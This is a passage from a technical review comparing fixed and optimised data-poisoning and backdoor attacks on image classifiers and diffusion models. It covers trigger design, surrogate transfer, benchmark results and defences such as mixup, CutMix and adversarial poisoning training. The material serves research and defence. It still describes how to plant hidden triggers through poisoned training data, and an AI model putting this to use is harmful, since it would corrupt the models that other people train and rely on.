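The first two terms give the hat with the amount of noise it should have at step t, and M(n + δ, t) is the clean model's output at that step when it starts from the triggered noise. The best δ already moves the clean model's output towards the hat, so the poisons need to change the model less.

| Victim | Share of data poisoned | Success with the baseline trigger | Success with the computed trigger |
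|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.16% | 0.4% | 72.0% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.39% | 74.9% | 85.8% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.62% | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.86% | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| Diffusion model, CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0% | 68% |
| Diffusion model, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0% | 93% |
| Diffusion model, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 38% | 98% |
| Diffusion model, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 96% | 99% |

In both experiments the advantage is very large at small poisoning budgets and nearly disappears at large ones. On ImageNet, 0.16 per cent is two images per class and 0.62 per cent is eight, so the baseline needs only six more images per class to perform about as well. The reduction in poisoned data is larger for diffusion models, where the computed trigger at 1 per cent poisoning nearly matched the baseline at 10 per cent.

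The baseline trigger for the diffusion model was a picture of a stop sign, the default in an earlier attack called VillanDiffusion. Truong and Le observed that a picture of glasses might work significantly better than a stop sign under identical conditions. A fairer test would compare the optimised trigger with the best of several fixed pictures. Truong and Le also blended their trigger over the whole image, while VillanDiffusion inserts its trigger as a patch, so some of the gain may come from covering more of the image rather than from optimisation.

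Their results also show that a trigger optimised for one purpose can be worse than an arbitrary picture at another. Another method, UIBDiffusion, computes its trigger using image classifiers instead of the diffusion model, mainly to make it hard to see. Its success rate was 16 per cent at a 5 per cent budget, compared with 38 per cent for the stop sign, and 74 per cent at a 10 per cent budget, compared with 96 per cent.

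The poisons may not account for all of these successes. Lin and colleagues optimised their noise until a clean ResNet-18 put images in the attacker's class, so a new ResNet-18 trained on the same dataset might make some of the same mistakes without any poisons. To measure the effect of the poisoning, an experimenter would have to run the same triggers on a clean network and subtract its success rate from the poisoned network's. This is less of a concern with a white square patch, because a clean network doesn't associate it with any particular class. When patched images get the attacker's label, the poisons are very probably the cause.

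### Fainter triggers

Optimisation can also make the trigger harder to see. Lin and colleagues measured visibility by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for smaller changes. Univ's pattern had a ratio of 19.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 28 steps out of 255. Lin and colleagues' noise had a ratio of 30 decibels at the standard setting, or about 8 steps. It was also more effective at small budgets, but raising the ratio to 32 or 34 lowered the success rate.

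In *PASTA*, the gain is almost entirely that the trigger is harder to see. The victim is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into squares, here of 16 × 16 pixels, and learns which squares to relate to one another. The attacker optimises a trigger that fits one square, alternating between a few rounds of adjusting the trigger and a few rounds of training the model. The objective penalises both visible changes and any shift in which squares the model attends to.

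Liu and colleagues poisoned 2 per cent of the data, or 1 per cent for ImageNet, and their attack succeeded between 98.7 and 99.99 per cent of the time on four datasets. A plain pasted square already succeeded between 97.8 and 99.9 per cent of the time, so the success rate had almost no room to improve. However, their attack changed the images far less. On ImageNet, the overall length of the change fell from 39.3 with the square to 2.3, about a seventeenth as large.

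They claim a second advantage, that the trigger works wherever the attacker puts it. It succeeded 97.70 per cent of the time on average across all 196 squares of an ImageNet picture, compared with 1.17 per cent for the plain square trigger. But their preliminary tests suggest that a fixed pattern can do this too. A random pattern pasted over the central square during training averaged 99.30 per cent across the same 196 positions. Patterns added more faintly to the centre averaged 79.76 per cent at a length of 1 and 98.89 per cent at a length of 4. The optimised trigger's strength lies between these two, so a similarly faint fixed pattern might come fairly close to its success rate.

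Liu and colleagues also trained their model with the trigger in nine different places, which is itself a fixed rule. In a preliminary test with an unoptimised pattern, alternating between two places raised the average success by about 10 per cent, unless both places were corners. The advantage of free placement therefore depends a lot on where the attacker inserts the trigger and on the transformer's design. In a small convolutional network, moving a fixed trigger by a few pixels broke the attack.

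### The price of a surrogate

Unlike a plain patch, each computed version depends on a network, and the attacks differ in how closely that network must resemble the victim's.

The noise used by Turner and colleagues still works when it is computed with a different architecture and dataset from the victim's. In their main tests, the attacker knew the victim's architecture and had access to similar data. They then computed the noise on a VGG-style network trained on a different dataset with the same ten classes. They chose that architecture as perhaps the least similar to the victim's ResNet. The attack was weaker but still clearly more effective than the patch alone. The noise only has to make images generally hard to classify, and an image that is hard for one network to classify is often hard for others.

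A mismatch lowers the success rate of *Sleeper Agent* more, because its poisons have to reproduce a particular direction in a network's parameter space. The success rates below are for 500 poisons on CIFAR-10.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, with retraining | 85.27% | 29.10% | 31.96% |
| Four networks, none of the victim's architecture | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% |
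| Six networks, some of the victim's architecture | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% |

When the attacker used a single surrogate, a change of architecture cut the success rate by more than half. Using several kinds of network as surrogates recovered part of that loss, even without retraining. An attacker who can guess a short list of likely architectures is therefore much better off than one who relies on a single architecture.

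The two attacks on diffusion models and vision transformers avoid the problem by assuming the attacker has more access. Truong and Le fine-tune the victim's model themselves and publish it for others to download. They usually compute the trigger on that same model, which takes about five minutes, while the fine-tuning takes roughly two hours. Liu and colleagues also control the whole training process. Neither set of results shows how well the trigger would work for someone who can only add pictures to another person's dataset.

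Lin and colleagues tested an attacker of that kind, with triggers computed on a public ResNet-18. With two images per class, the smallest budget, these triggers succeeded 79.35 per cent of the time on the larger ResNet-50 but only 5.10 per cent on a vision transformer. With eight images per class, the rate on the transformer rose to 75.37 per cent.

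## Benchmarks and surveys that set the two families side by side

Most of the success rates so far come from the papers that introduced the attacks, where the inventors chose the test conditions. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran six attacks under common conditions. Four are triggerless: feature collision, the convex polytope, the bullseye polytope and gradient matching. The other two are Turner and colleagues' label-consistent backdoor and the hidden-trigger backdoor.

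### Similar success rates from dissimilar experiments

The researchers first re-created an original experiment for four of the attacks. They kept most of the original settings, but drew the targets and classes at random and ran 100 trials of each.

| Attack | Poisons | Victim's network | Victim's training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | AlexNet variant | Fine-tuning of all layers | 92% |
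| Convex polytope | 5 | ResNet-18 | Last-layer retraining | 88% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 500 | Narrow ResNet | From scratch | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 | AlexNet variant | Last-layer retraining | 69% |

The success rates look similar, but the attacks used between 5 and 800 poisons, and the victim models were trained in three different ways. The limits on pixel changes also differed. The polytope attack could change each colour value by up to 25.5 steps, and the two backdoors by up to 16. Feature collision had no fixed limit, only a penalty on large changes, so when Zhu and colleagues compared it with their polytope attack, the two were under different constraints.

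The original papers also used few trials, with 30 per experiment for feature collision, 50 for the polytope and 10 for the hidden trigger on CIFAR-10. The feature-collision experiments mostly used frogs and airplanes, and the polytope experiments used frogs and ships. This choice of classes did not raise the success rates in the re-created experiments, where the two attacks succeeded 80 and 83 per cent of the time on the original pairs and 92 and 88 per cent on random pairs.

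In every experiment in the table except the one with training from scratch, the victim fine-tunes the network on images from the same dataset it was pretrained on. This is unrealistic, because people usually download a network to teach it something new.

### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues then altered these experiments one condition at a time. The figures are success rates in per cent.

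| Change | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Label-consistent backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Usual data preparation and optimiser | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel bound of 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Feature layers trained on a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |
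| Target image mirrored | 7 | 40 | – | – |

(Two of the unchanged values are there because the original experiment already met the condition. The polytope's victim was a ResNet-18, and the label-consistent backdoor's poisons came from a different architecture. For the polytope with the usual data preparation, the main text gives 19 per cent instead of 12.)

The usual data augmentation, here random crops and mirroring, weakened every attack. The label-consistent backdoor's success rate fell furthest, from 86 per cent to 1 per cent. Much of this fall is probably due to placing the patch only in the lower right corner, since Turner and colleagues had avoided the same problem by putting copies in all four corners.

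Schwarzschild and colleagues also say that the success of poisoning depends on the optimiser, the procedure that sets the size and direction of each training step. They write that networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent are harder to poison than those trained with Adam, a popular alternative. Their results with data augmentation support this for the polytope attack, which succeeded 37 per cent of the time with Adam and 12 per cent with gradient descent. Feature collision, however, succeeded more often with gradient descent (51 per cent) than with Adam (42 per cent).

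The effect of architecture depends on what the attacker optimises. Feature collision and the hidden trigger both target a position in one network's feature space, and both lost most of their success when the victim used a ResNet-18. The success rate of the label-consistent backdoor, whose noise is less tied to one architecture, fell by only six points.

Mirroring the target tests how closely a triggerless attack depends on the exact photograph. The researchers could not take new pictures of the objects in CIFAR-10, so they used mirror images in place of different views. Feature collision's success rate dropped to 7 per cent, while the polytope attack still worked 40 per cent of the time. The victim models had trained without mirrored images. A model trained with such augmentation may treat the two versions of a picture more alike, so feature collision's drop could be smaller in practice.

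The researchers also varied the size of the dataset, always poisoning 1 per cent of it. As the number of training images rose from 500 to 50,000, the polytope's success rate fell from 100 to 26 per cent and feature collision's rose from 46 to 78. The label-consistent backdoor stayed below 10 per cent with up to 200 poisons, then reached 30 per cent with 300, 68 with 400 and 92 with 500. The two-number example has a similar threshold because its backdoor depends on the number of poisons, not their share of the data. In the real experiment, a larger dataset also means more training updates, which may account for some of the rise.

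Both backdoors worked better with larger patches. Enlarging the hidden trigger from 3 × 3 to 8 × 8 pixels raised its success rate from 20 to 69 per cent. The pattern also mattered. The label-consistent backdoor had a success rate of 86 per cent with its original 3 × 3 pattern, but 2 per cent when the researchers used the hidden-trigger attack's patch, shrunk to the same size. An arbitrarily chosen trigger can evidently work very poorly, at least when a tight pixel bound keeps it faint.

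### The common protocol

In their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues fixed the conditions that had varied. Every attack has an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. A seeded random procedure picks the targets and the images to poison, so all the attacks face the same tasks. A backdoor attacker may use any 5 × 5 patch. The attacker receives the parameters of one trained network, which is a ResNet-18 in the CIFAR-10 tests. The victims use data augmentation.

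In the CIFAR-10 test of last-layer retraining, the feature layers come from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset with 100 classes. The victim retrains on 2,500 images, 25 of which are poisons. The white-box figure is for the network the attacker holds, and the black-box figure is the average for two other architectures. In the test of training from scratch, 500 of the 50,000 training images are poisons, and the researchers ran 100 trials on each of three architectures. They repeated the benchmark on TinyImageNet with 250 poisons, but ran only 25 trials of training from scratch because of the compute required.

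| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer, white-box | CIFAR-10, last layer, black-box | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, last layer, white-box | TinyImageNet, last layer, black-box | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.67% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
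| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.67% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

The four older attacks, which had succeeded 69 to 92 per cent of the time in their original settings, succeeded only about 1 to 3 per cent of the time against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch. Gradient matching reached 26 per cent. Three of the older attacks had originally been tested in settings much easier for the attacker than training from scratch. The label-consistent backdoor is a better comparison, because its original test also trained the network from scratch and used 500 poisons. In the separate tests, the usual data preparation alone had cut its success rate to 1 per cent, and the tighter pixel bound alone had cut it to 10 per cent, so either change is enough to explain most of the fall.

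Rates this low may not reflect the poisons at all. An unpoisoned ResNet-18 trained in this way misclassifies about 5 per cent of test images, which it spreads over nine wrong classes. It therefore gives a randomly chosen wrong label to about 0.6 per cent of images. The older attacks succeeded on between 0 and 4 of the 100 targets for each architecture, too few to rank them or, in most cases, to distinguish them from ordinary errors. (The figure of 2.67 per cent for the hidden trigger may also be a slip, since the separate results of 0, 4 and 1 per cent average 1.67.)

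The average for gradient matching combines very different results across architectures. It succeeded 45 per cent of the time on a ResNet-18, the architecture the attacker had, but 25 per cent on MobileNetV2 and 8 per cent on VGG11. On TinyImageNet, the bullseye polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44 per cent) and gradient matching in 8 of 25 (32 per cent). Goldblum and colleagues report in their survey that the bullseye polytope outperforms gradient matching there, but the difference could easily be chance.

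The ranking also changes with the budget. With 25 poisons and last-layer retraining on CIFAR-10, the convex polytope attack had a success rate of 33 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for feature collision. With 250 poisons, feature collision led by 93 per cent to 49. The extra poisons had no clear effect on the backdoors, whose white-box success rates stayed between 1 and 10 per cent. The appendix gives different last-layer figures for several attacks with 25 poisons, including 2 per cent instead of 10 for the hidden trigger, so the order of the two backdoors is uncertain even in the easier setting.

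Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether their budgets were realistic by searching Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class. The most common source supplied between 5 (for frogs) and 14 (for dogs) of the first 100 results. Both CIFAR-10 budgets are 10 per cent of the poisoned class, about the share an attacker would control by owning the most common source. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, 10 per cent of one class would be 0.01 per cent of all the images.

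### The attack that nobody entered

The benchmark's rules exclude the patch backdoor of Gu and colleagues, which uses a visible pattern and false labels, so the low backdoor scores do not show how well it would have done. Both backdoors in the benchmark are optimised and keep the true labels. The bound of 8 steps also applies to the whole poisoned image, so even the label-consistent backdoor can add its training patch only faintly.

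They do not rule out faint fixed patterns either. Yang and colleagues' checkerboard worked on CIFAR-10 with few poisons and true labels, so a faint backdoor evidently does not need a computed pattern. The attack would not qualify for the benchmark as it stands, because its bound of 10 steps is slightly looser than the benchmark's and its checkerboard covers the whole image instead of a 5 × 5 patch.

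The scoring also gives a backdoor no credit for its main advantage, which is that it can work on many images. Each trial has one target image, to which the backdoor attacks add their patch, so a backdoor that would work on thousands of patched photographs counts as one success, the same as a triggerless attack that works on a single image. This makes the two kinds of attack comparable on a narrow task, but it favours the attack that can devote its whole budget to that one image.

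A later result suggests that the older backdoors did badly because of how they computed their poisons, not because they used a trigger. *Sleeper Agent*, which applies gradient matching to a backdoor, succeeded 37.32 per cent of the time on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with 500 poisons and a bound of 8 steps. In the benchmark, with the same architecture, budget and bound, triggerless gradient matching succeeded 45 per cent of the time and the hidden-trigger backdoor never succeeded. The comparison is rough, because *Sleeper Agent* used an 8 × 8 patch and its own choice of targets.

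### A benchmark with only backdoors

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes the patch backdoor of Gu and colleagues. It implements 20 backdoor attacks and 32 defences, and tests 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences on four datasets and four network architectures, at five poisoning rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent. It defines the attack success rate as the share of poisoned test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. It includes no triggerless attacks, and this measure would need changing for them because they leave the test input unchanged.

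The collection contains both fixed and optimised backdoors, but they also differ in other ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of optimisation. Eight of the 20 attacks involve control of the victim's training as well as the data. The label-consistent backdoor needs only the data, but it keeps the true labels, whereas the plain patch changes them. The collection also omits the hidden-trigger backdoor and *Sleeper Agent*, the attacks that keep a patch out of the training data altogether.

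The most similar attacks across the two families are the blended pattern of Chen and colleagues and an attack that optimises a smooth, low-frequency pattern. Both cover the whole image, use false labels and need access only to the data. But Wu and colleagues observe that the optimised pattern has no limit on how much it may change the image, and suggest that this explains its poor score on one measure of image quality. If it outperformed the blended pattern, the cause could be how much it changes the image rather than the optimisation.

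Using the same poisoning rate for every attack doesn't make the comparison fair either. On CIFAR-10, 10 per cent is 5,000 images, as many as a whole class contains. An attacker who uses false labels can take them from all the classes, but one who keeps the true labels would have to poison every image of the target class, which Turner and colleagues found reduces accuracy on clean images of that class. On CIFAR-100, each class has only 1 per cent of the training images, so a clean-label attack with one target class cannot reach the two highest rates.

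The benchmark is more useful for understanding fixed triggers. Wu and colleagues compared ways of choosing which images to poison, using four attacks with false labels. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, choosing images at random generally worked better than choosing those for which a clean network had the lowest confidence in the true label. *Sleeper Agent*, however, had gained a lot from choosing images with large gradients, which also tend to be hard to classify. Its poisoned images keep their true labels, which may explain the difference, because an easily recognised object makes the network rely more on the trigger when the label is false and less when it is true.

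Wu and colleagues also tested the common belief that networks learn a backdoor faster than the real task. This was true of the blended pattern and of a faint wave laid over the image, especially with more poisoned images or a stronger pattern. With the small patch, the loss on poisoned images sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, although the attack eventually worked. They suggest that cropping and other augmentation interfere with such a small patch.

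### Three ways of sorting the same attacks

The categories that surveys use influence which attacks researchers compare, although surveys have no success rates of their own. The table shows how three surveys classify four of the attacks.

| Attack | Goldblum and colleagues | *Wild Patterns Reloaded* | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | Training and testing; works without knowledge of the model | Backdoor; patch in training and at test time | Heuristic rule |
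| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Training and testing; tailored to a model | Backdoor; feature collision in training, patch at test time | Feature-space attack |
| Feature collision | Training only; feature collision | Targeted; feature collision | Feature-space attack |
| Gradient matching | Training only; bilevel optimisation | Targeted; bilevel optimisation | Bilevel optimisation |

Goldblum and colleagues divide attacks first by whether the attacker needs access to the model's inputs after deployment. This division suits someone protecting a particular system, who may know whether an outsider could put a sticker in front of the camera. Goldblum and colleagues call backdoors significantly more potent because the trigger lets the attacker control a much broader range of inputs. This advantage separates attackers who can alter the inputs from those who can't, and it applies equally to fixed and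 computed triggers.

Within backdoors, Goldblum and colleagues distinguish attacks that ignore the model from attacks tailored to one, which is close to the distinction between fixed rules and optimisation. This makes it natural to contrast the plain patch with the hidden trigger. But the hidden trigger is in a different chapter from feature collision, although, as they point out, the two use almost the same objective. A reader who follows only the headings could miss that the hidden trigger and feature collision fail for the same reason when the victim retrains the feature layers.

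*Wild Patterns Reloaded* starts with the attacker's goal, which may be to cause errors in general, on chosen inputs or on inputs with a trigger. Its main table then has separate columns for the change to the training data and the change to the test input. This makes it the most useful of the three schemes for judging a fixed rule, because a reader can hold the test-time patch constant and compare the training changes, from a pasted patch to a feature collision to *Sleeper Agent*'s approximate bilevel optimisation. The table also records whether the attacker must know the test samples in advance. The survey criticises triggerless attacks that researchers optimise and test on the same image. Schwarzschild and colleagues exposed this weakness by mirroring the target.

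The same table can also mislead because it lists the patch backdoor of Gu and colleagues only under outsourced training, which suggests that the method needs control of the victim's training. Chen and colleagues had planted similar fixed triggers through the data alone, but the survey lists their work in other rows. The survey also describes bilevel methods as the only effective ones against a victim who trains from scratch. This is fair for triggerless attacks with true labels, but fixed triggers with false labels had worked against such victims since 2017.

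According to the survey, triggers chosen without optimisation need less computation but may be less effective and easier to detect. It supports the claim that bilevel backdoors are more effective and better at countering defences by citing three papers that introduced such attacks. One of them, *Sleeper Agent*, limited its main comparison to clean-label attacks under a tight pixel bound.

Zhao and colleagues classify attacks in two ways. One resembles the other surveys, with separate categories for goals, the attacker's knowledge and other characteristics. The other sorts attacks by algorithm into six families: heuristic rules, label flipping, feature-space attacks, bilevel optimisation, influence-based methods and generative models. (Influence-based methods estimate how much each training example affects a prediction.) Sorting by algorithm puts the hidden-trigger attack with feature collision,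 which makes their shared technique obvious. But it doesn't show which attacks use a trigger, so success rates that measure different things could appear under one heading.

Sorting by algorithm also encourages readers to compare the "heuristic" and "bilevel" families directly. The obvious representatives are the patch backdoor and *Witches' Brew*, but these differ in much more than how the attacker makes the poison. Zhao and colleagues' table of algorithms lists the models and applications for each attack but not budgets or success rates. Readers have to look those up in the original experiments, which were run under the differing conditions that Schwarzschild and colleagues found.

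## What defence trials reveal about the two families

None of the benchmarks tests a plain patch alongside gradient matching, but Borgnia and colleagues did in an experiment on defences. They ran both attacks on CIFAR-10 against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, then changed the training procedure and measured how far each attack's success fell.

Their main defences are two kinds of data augmentation that practitioners already used to improve accuracy. Mixup blends two training images, and blends their labels in the same proportions:

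> new image = λ × (image A) + (1 − λ) × (image B)
>
> new label = λ × (label A) + (1 − λ) × (label B)

If A shows a truck, B shows a deer and λ is 0.7, the result looks like a double exposure and its label is 70 per cent truck and 30 per cent deer. CutMix instead copies a rectangle from a random place in B and pastes it over the same place in A. If the rectangle covers 30 per cent of the picture, the label is the same.

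### Cutting up a patch

For the backdoor, Borgnia and colleagues put a 4 × 4 patch on images of one class and kept their true labels. They patched all 5,000 images of the class or a tenth of them. They also patched test images from another class and measured how many the network assigned to the poisoned class. The original paper averaged four runs. An extended version, *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), repeated the test with 20 runs.

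| Victim's training | Whole class patched, 4 runs | Whole class patched, 20 runs | Tenth of class patched, 4 runs | Tenth of class patched, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 98.3% | 57% | 45.6% |
| Mixup | 100% | 99.8% | 42% | 23.9% |
| CutMix | 36% | 14.1% | 23% | 7.0% |

The defences rank the same in both versions, but some figures changed a lot, so four runs were too few to measure them precisely.

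Mixup fails when every truck carries the patch because it preserves the link between patch and label. A mixture that is 70 per cent truck shows the patch at 70 per cent strength and has a label that is 70 per cent truck. The network can still predict the truck's share of the label from the patch alone, so training does little to teach it what a truck looks like. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. With the whole class patched, clean accuracy fell from about 94 per cent to 85, roughly the drop expected if the network misclassified every unpatched truck. Mixup left it at 85 per cent, while CutMix brought it back to 94.

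CutMix breaks the link between the patch and the "truck" label, so the network has to learn about trucks themselves. The pasted rectangle may cover the patch on a truck, leaving an image that is still mostly truck, and labelled mostly truck, but has no patch. It may also cut the patch in two, or carry a truck's patch onto a picture of a deer whose label is only slightly truck.

When only a tenth of the trucks have the patch, the network can also learn to recognise the class from the clean ones, and mixup helps somewhat. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, credits mixup and CutMix with diluting backdoor triggers, but for mixup this holds only when part of the class is clean.

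### Averaging faint noise

Borgnia and colleagues tested gradient matching with a budget of 1 per cent and an ℓ∞ bound of 16 steps. They report averages over 20 runs, each with a random target image and a random wrong label. In the table, "recomputed" means that the attacker knew the defence when computing the poisons.

| Victim's training | Original attack | Recomputed attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
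| Ordinary | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |
| Private training, little noise | 77% | 86% | 91.33% |
| Private training, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |

Cutout blacks out a random rectangle of an image. MaxUp makes several altered copies of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Differentially private training limits the size of each gradient and adds random noise to it, so that a few examples cannot have much influence. Borgnia and colleagues say that augmentation barely reduces accuracy, but the two strongest kinds reduced it by 4.6 and 6 percentage points.

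A tenth of a CIFAR-10 class is 500 images, or 1 per cent of the dataset, so the patch and the computed noise had the same budget. Both kept the true labels. The patch succeeded 57 per cent of the time and the noise 90 per cent, but these rates are weak evidence that optimisation beats a fixed rule. The patch had to work on a whole class of images, while the noise had an easier task because it had to work on only one known photograph per run. The two attacks also have different kinds of pixel bound, and the 57 per cent comes from four runs and fell to 45.6 per cent with more runs. It is safer to compare each attack with itself under different defences.

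Two-image mixup halved the success of gradient matching, while CutMix only reduced it from 90 to 75 per cent. Averaging two pictures equally shrinks noise of 16 steps to 8, and averaging four shrinks it to 4. Mixup also blends in other pictures and changes the label, although the attacker computed the noise for one picture with one label. A patch starts with more contrast, so a white patch on mid-grey still stands out by about 32 steps at a quarter of its strength. CutMix leaves the noise at full strength wherever it doesn't paste, so much of the poison survives. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that mixup also helps by pushing the network to change its output gradually between training images, which makes it harder to give a single target a label that differs from its neighbours'.

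The rule that cutting stops patches and averaging stops noise does not hold for every attack. The extended paper tested both defences on four more attacks, with 20 trials each.

| Attack | No defence | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Convex polytope | 95% | 70% | 50% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 65% | 25% | 15% |

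CutMix did at least as well as mixup in every comparison, although some of the differences were only two trials. The hidden-trigger result fits the rule least well, because that attack never puts a patch in the training images, so CutMix had only computed noise to cut up.

The extended paper also gives mixup a theoretical basis in differential privacy. Suppose that two datasets D and D′ differ in one example. A random procedure is (ε, δ)-private if, for every set of possible outcomes,

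> probability under D ≤ e^ε × (probability under D′) + δ

When ε and δ are small, a single example can hardly affect the result. The paper proves that averaging k images before adding random noise makes ε at least k times smaller than it would be with the noise alone. Each image makes up only 1/k of the mixture, so the same noise hides it better.

This guarantee applies to both fixed and computed poisons, but it weakens as their number grows. If δ is zero, P poisons can change a probability by a factor of up to e^(Pε). With 500 poisons, ε must be no higher than 0.002 to keep that factor to e, or about 2.7. Averaging reduces the influence of each picture, but 5,000 pictures with the same patch can still push the network in the same direction.

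### Recomputing an attack and replacing one

Gradient matching recovered much of its strength when the attacker took the defence into account. Borgnia and colleagues tested this adaptive attack by training the attacker's surrogate with the same augmentation as the victim and computing the poisons on that surrogate. Four-image mixup had cut the original attack's success rate to 5 per cent, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it 55 per cent of the time.

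The rise from 45 to 72 per cent under two-image mixup is less certain. The extended version gives the second figure as 72.73 per cent, which is impossible with 20 runs but matches 8 successes in 11. If it comes from 11 runs, its standard error is about 13 percentage points, and chance could explain part of the rise.

Under CutMix, the recomputed attack did slightly worse than the original. Borgnia and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker can't predict where the rectangle will fall. Under mixup, all of the noise remains in the picture but is fainter, which the attacker can plan for.

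An optimised poison is calculated using a surrogate, which is the attacker's model of the victim. When the victim adopts a defence, the attacker can train the surrogate in the same way and recompute the poison. A fixed patch is not calculated from a surrogate, so the attacker cannot adapt it like this. If a defence stops the patch, the attacker has to devise another rule, as Turner and colleagues did with their four-corner patch, and that takes insight into why the first one failed. The fixed patch also has an advantage, since it does not rely on a guess about the victim's training that a new defence could make wrong.

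Attackers may find random defences harder to plan for. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, give each training image a fixed perturbation of up to 16 steps, as large as possible without changing the network's output much. They also add fresh random noise of up to 16 steps each time they train the network on the image. They reason that a computed poison works only if its gradient closely matches a particular direction, so even a slight change can spoil it. Their defence cut the success rate of gradient matching from 75 per cent to zero, but lowered clean accuracy from 93.50 to 91.52 per cent.

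They argue that an attacker cannot adapt, because p pixels allow 2^p patterns of plus-or-minus noise. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, since an attacker can sample a few random patterns instead of listing them all, just as gradient matching samples random crops. Their experiment is better evidence. The defence reduced *Sleeper Agent*'s success rate from 83.48 to 21.52 per cent. When they recomputed the attack with samples of the random noise and with earlier fixed perturbations, its success rate rose to 30.50 per cent, an increase within the reported errors.

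The defence is weaker when the victim retrains only the last layer. In that setting, the bullseye polytope attack still succeeded 35 per cent of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 92 to 79 per cent.

*PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) goes further in disturbing the poison by passing each training image through a network that redraws it from a codebook of 512 learned elements. It reports near-perfect protection from gradient matching, the bullseye polytope and *Narcissus*, which are all optimised attacks. A bold patch would probably survive random noise of the size that Liu and colleagues used, but it is harder to predict whether it would survive redrawing.

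### Training on simulated poisons

In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping and colleagues had the defender carry out poisoning attacks during training. Against computed noise, the method works like this:

1. Split each batch of training images at random into pretend poisons, which make up three-quarters in the main tests, and pretend targets.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common class among the pretend poisons.
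3. Run five steps of gradient matching to compute noise that would push the network towards that wrong label.
4. Train the network on the noisy images and the targets, all with their correct labels.

The defender has an advantage over a real attacker, because the simulated attack uses the network itself instead of a surrogate.

In tests with models trained from scratch, this training cut the success of gradient matching from 90 per cent to zero in 20 trials, even though the attacker's surrogate had been trained with the same defence. No successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent. Training against simulated gradient matching also protected against other attacks. It reduced the hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate from 55.59 to 3.32 per cent, lower than the 24.78 per cent that Geiping and colleagues got by simulating the hidden-trigger attack itself.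 However, the defence lowered clean accuracy from 92.01 to 88.32 per cent and increased training time from 16 minutes to over four hours.

To test patch backdoors, Geiping and colleagues put a 4 × 4 trigger on 5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, or half of one class. The trigger was either a pattern of random black, white and coloured pixels or a tiny Firefox logo. The defender did not know the trigger and pasted other patches onto images during training.

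| Patches in the defender's training | Success of random-pixel trigger | Success of logo trigger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.89% | 79.68% | 17 minutes |
| Random pixels | 29.77% | 66.06% | 20 minutes |
| Computed worst-case patches | 62.70% | 79.86% | About 6 hours |
| Pieces of other training images | 25.80% | 25.62% | 17 minutes |

The best defence against both triggers was pasting in pieces of other images and mixing the labels to match, which is CutMix with a rectangle of fixed size. It took no longer than ordinary training. Random-pixel patches protected mostly against random-pixel triggers.

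The six-hour defence probably did so badly because it never found the worst patch. Geiping and colleagues optimised only the colours, for five small steps, and chose the position and shape at random. They also borrowed the gradient-matching objective, which may not suit patches. Their result shows how difficult the optimisation is, but a better method might still find patches worth training on. So far, optimisation has worked well for the defender against faint noise over the whole image, but a fixed rule has worked better against patches.

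The defence becomes mixup if the simulated attack is watermarking with a faint copy of the target, and cutout if the attack pastes a plain grey patch. Geiping and colleagues therefore treat the augmentations that Borgnia and colleagues tested as special cases of their own method.

### Filtering the training data

A filter removes suspected poisons before the final training. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and removes the images that lie furthest along it. Activation clustering splits the features of each class into two groups and treats one as suspect.

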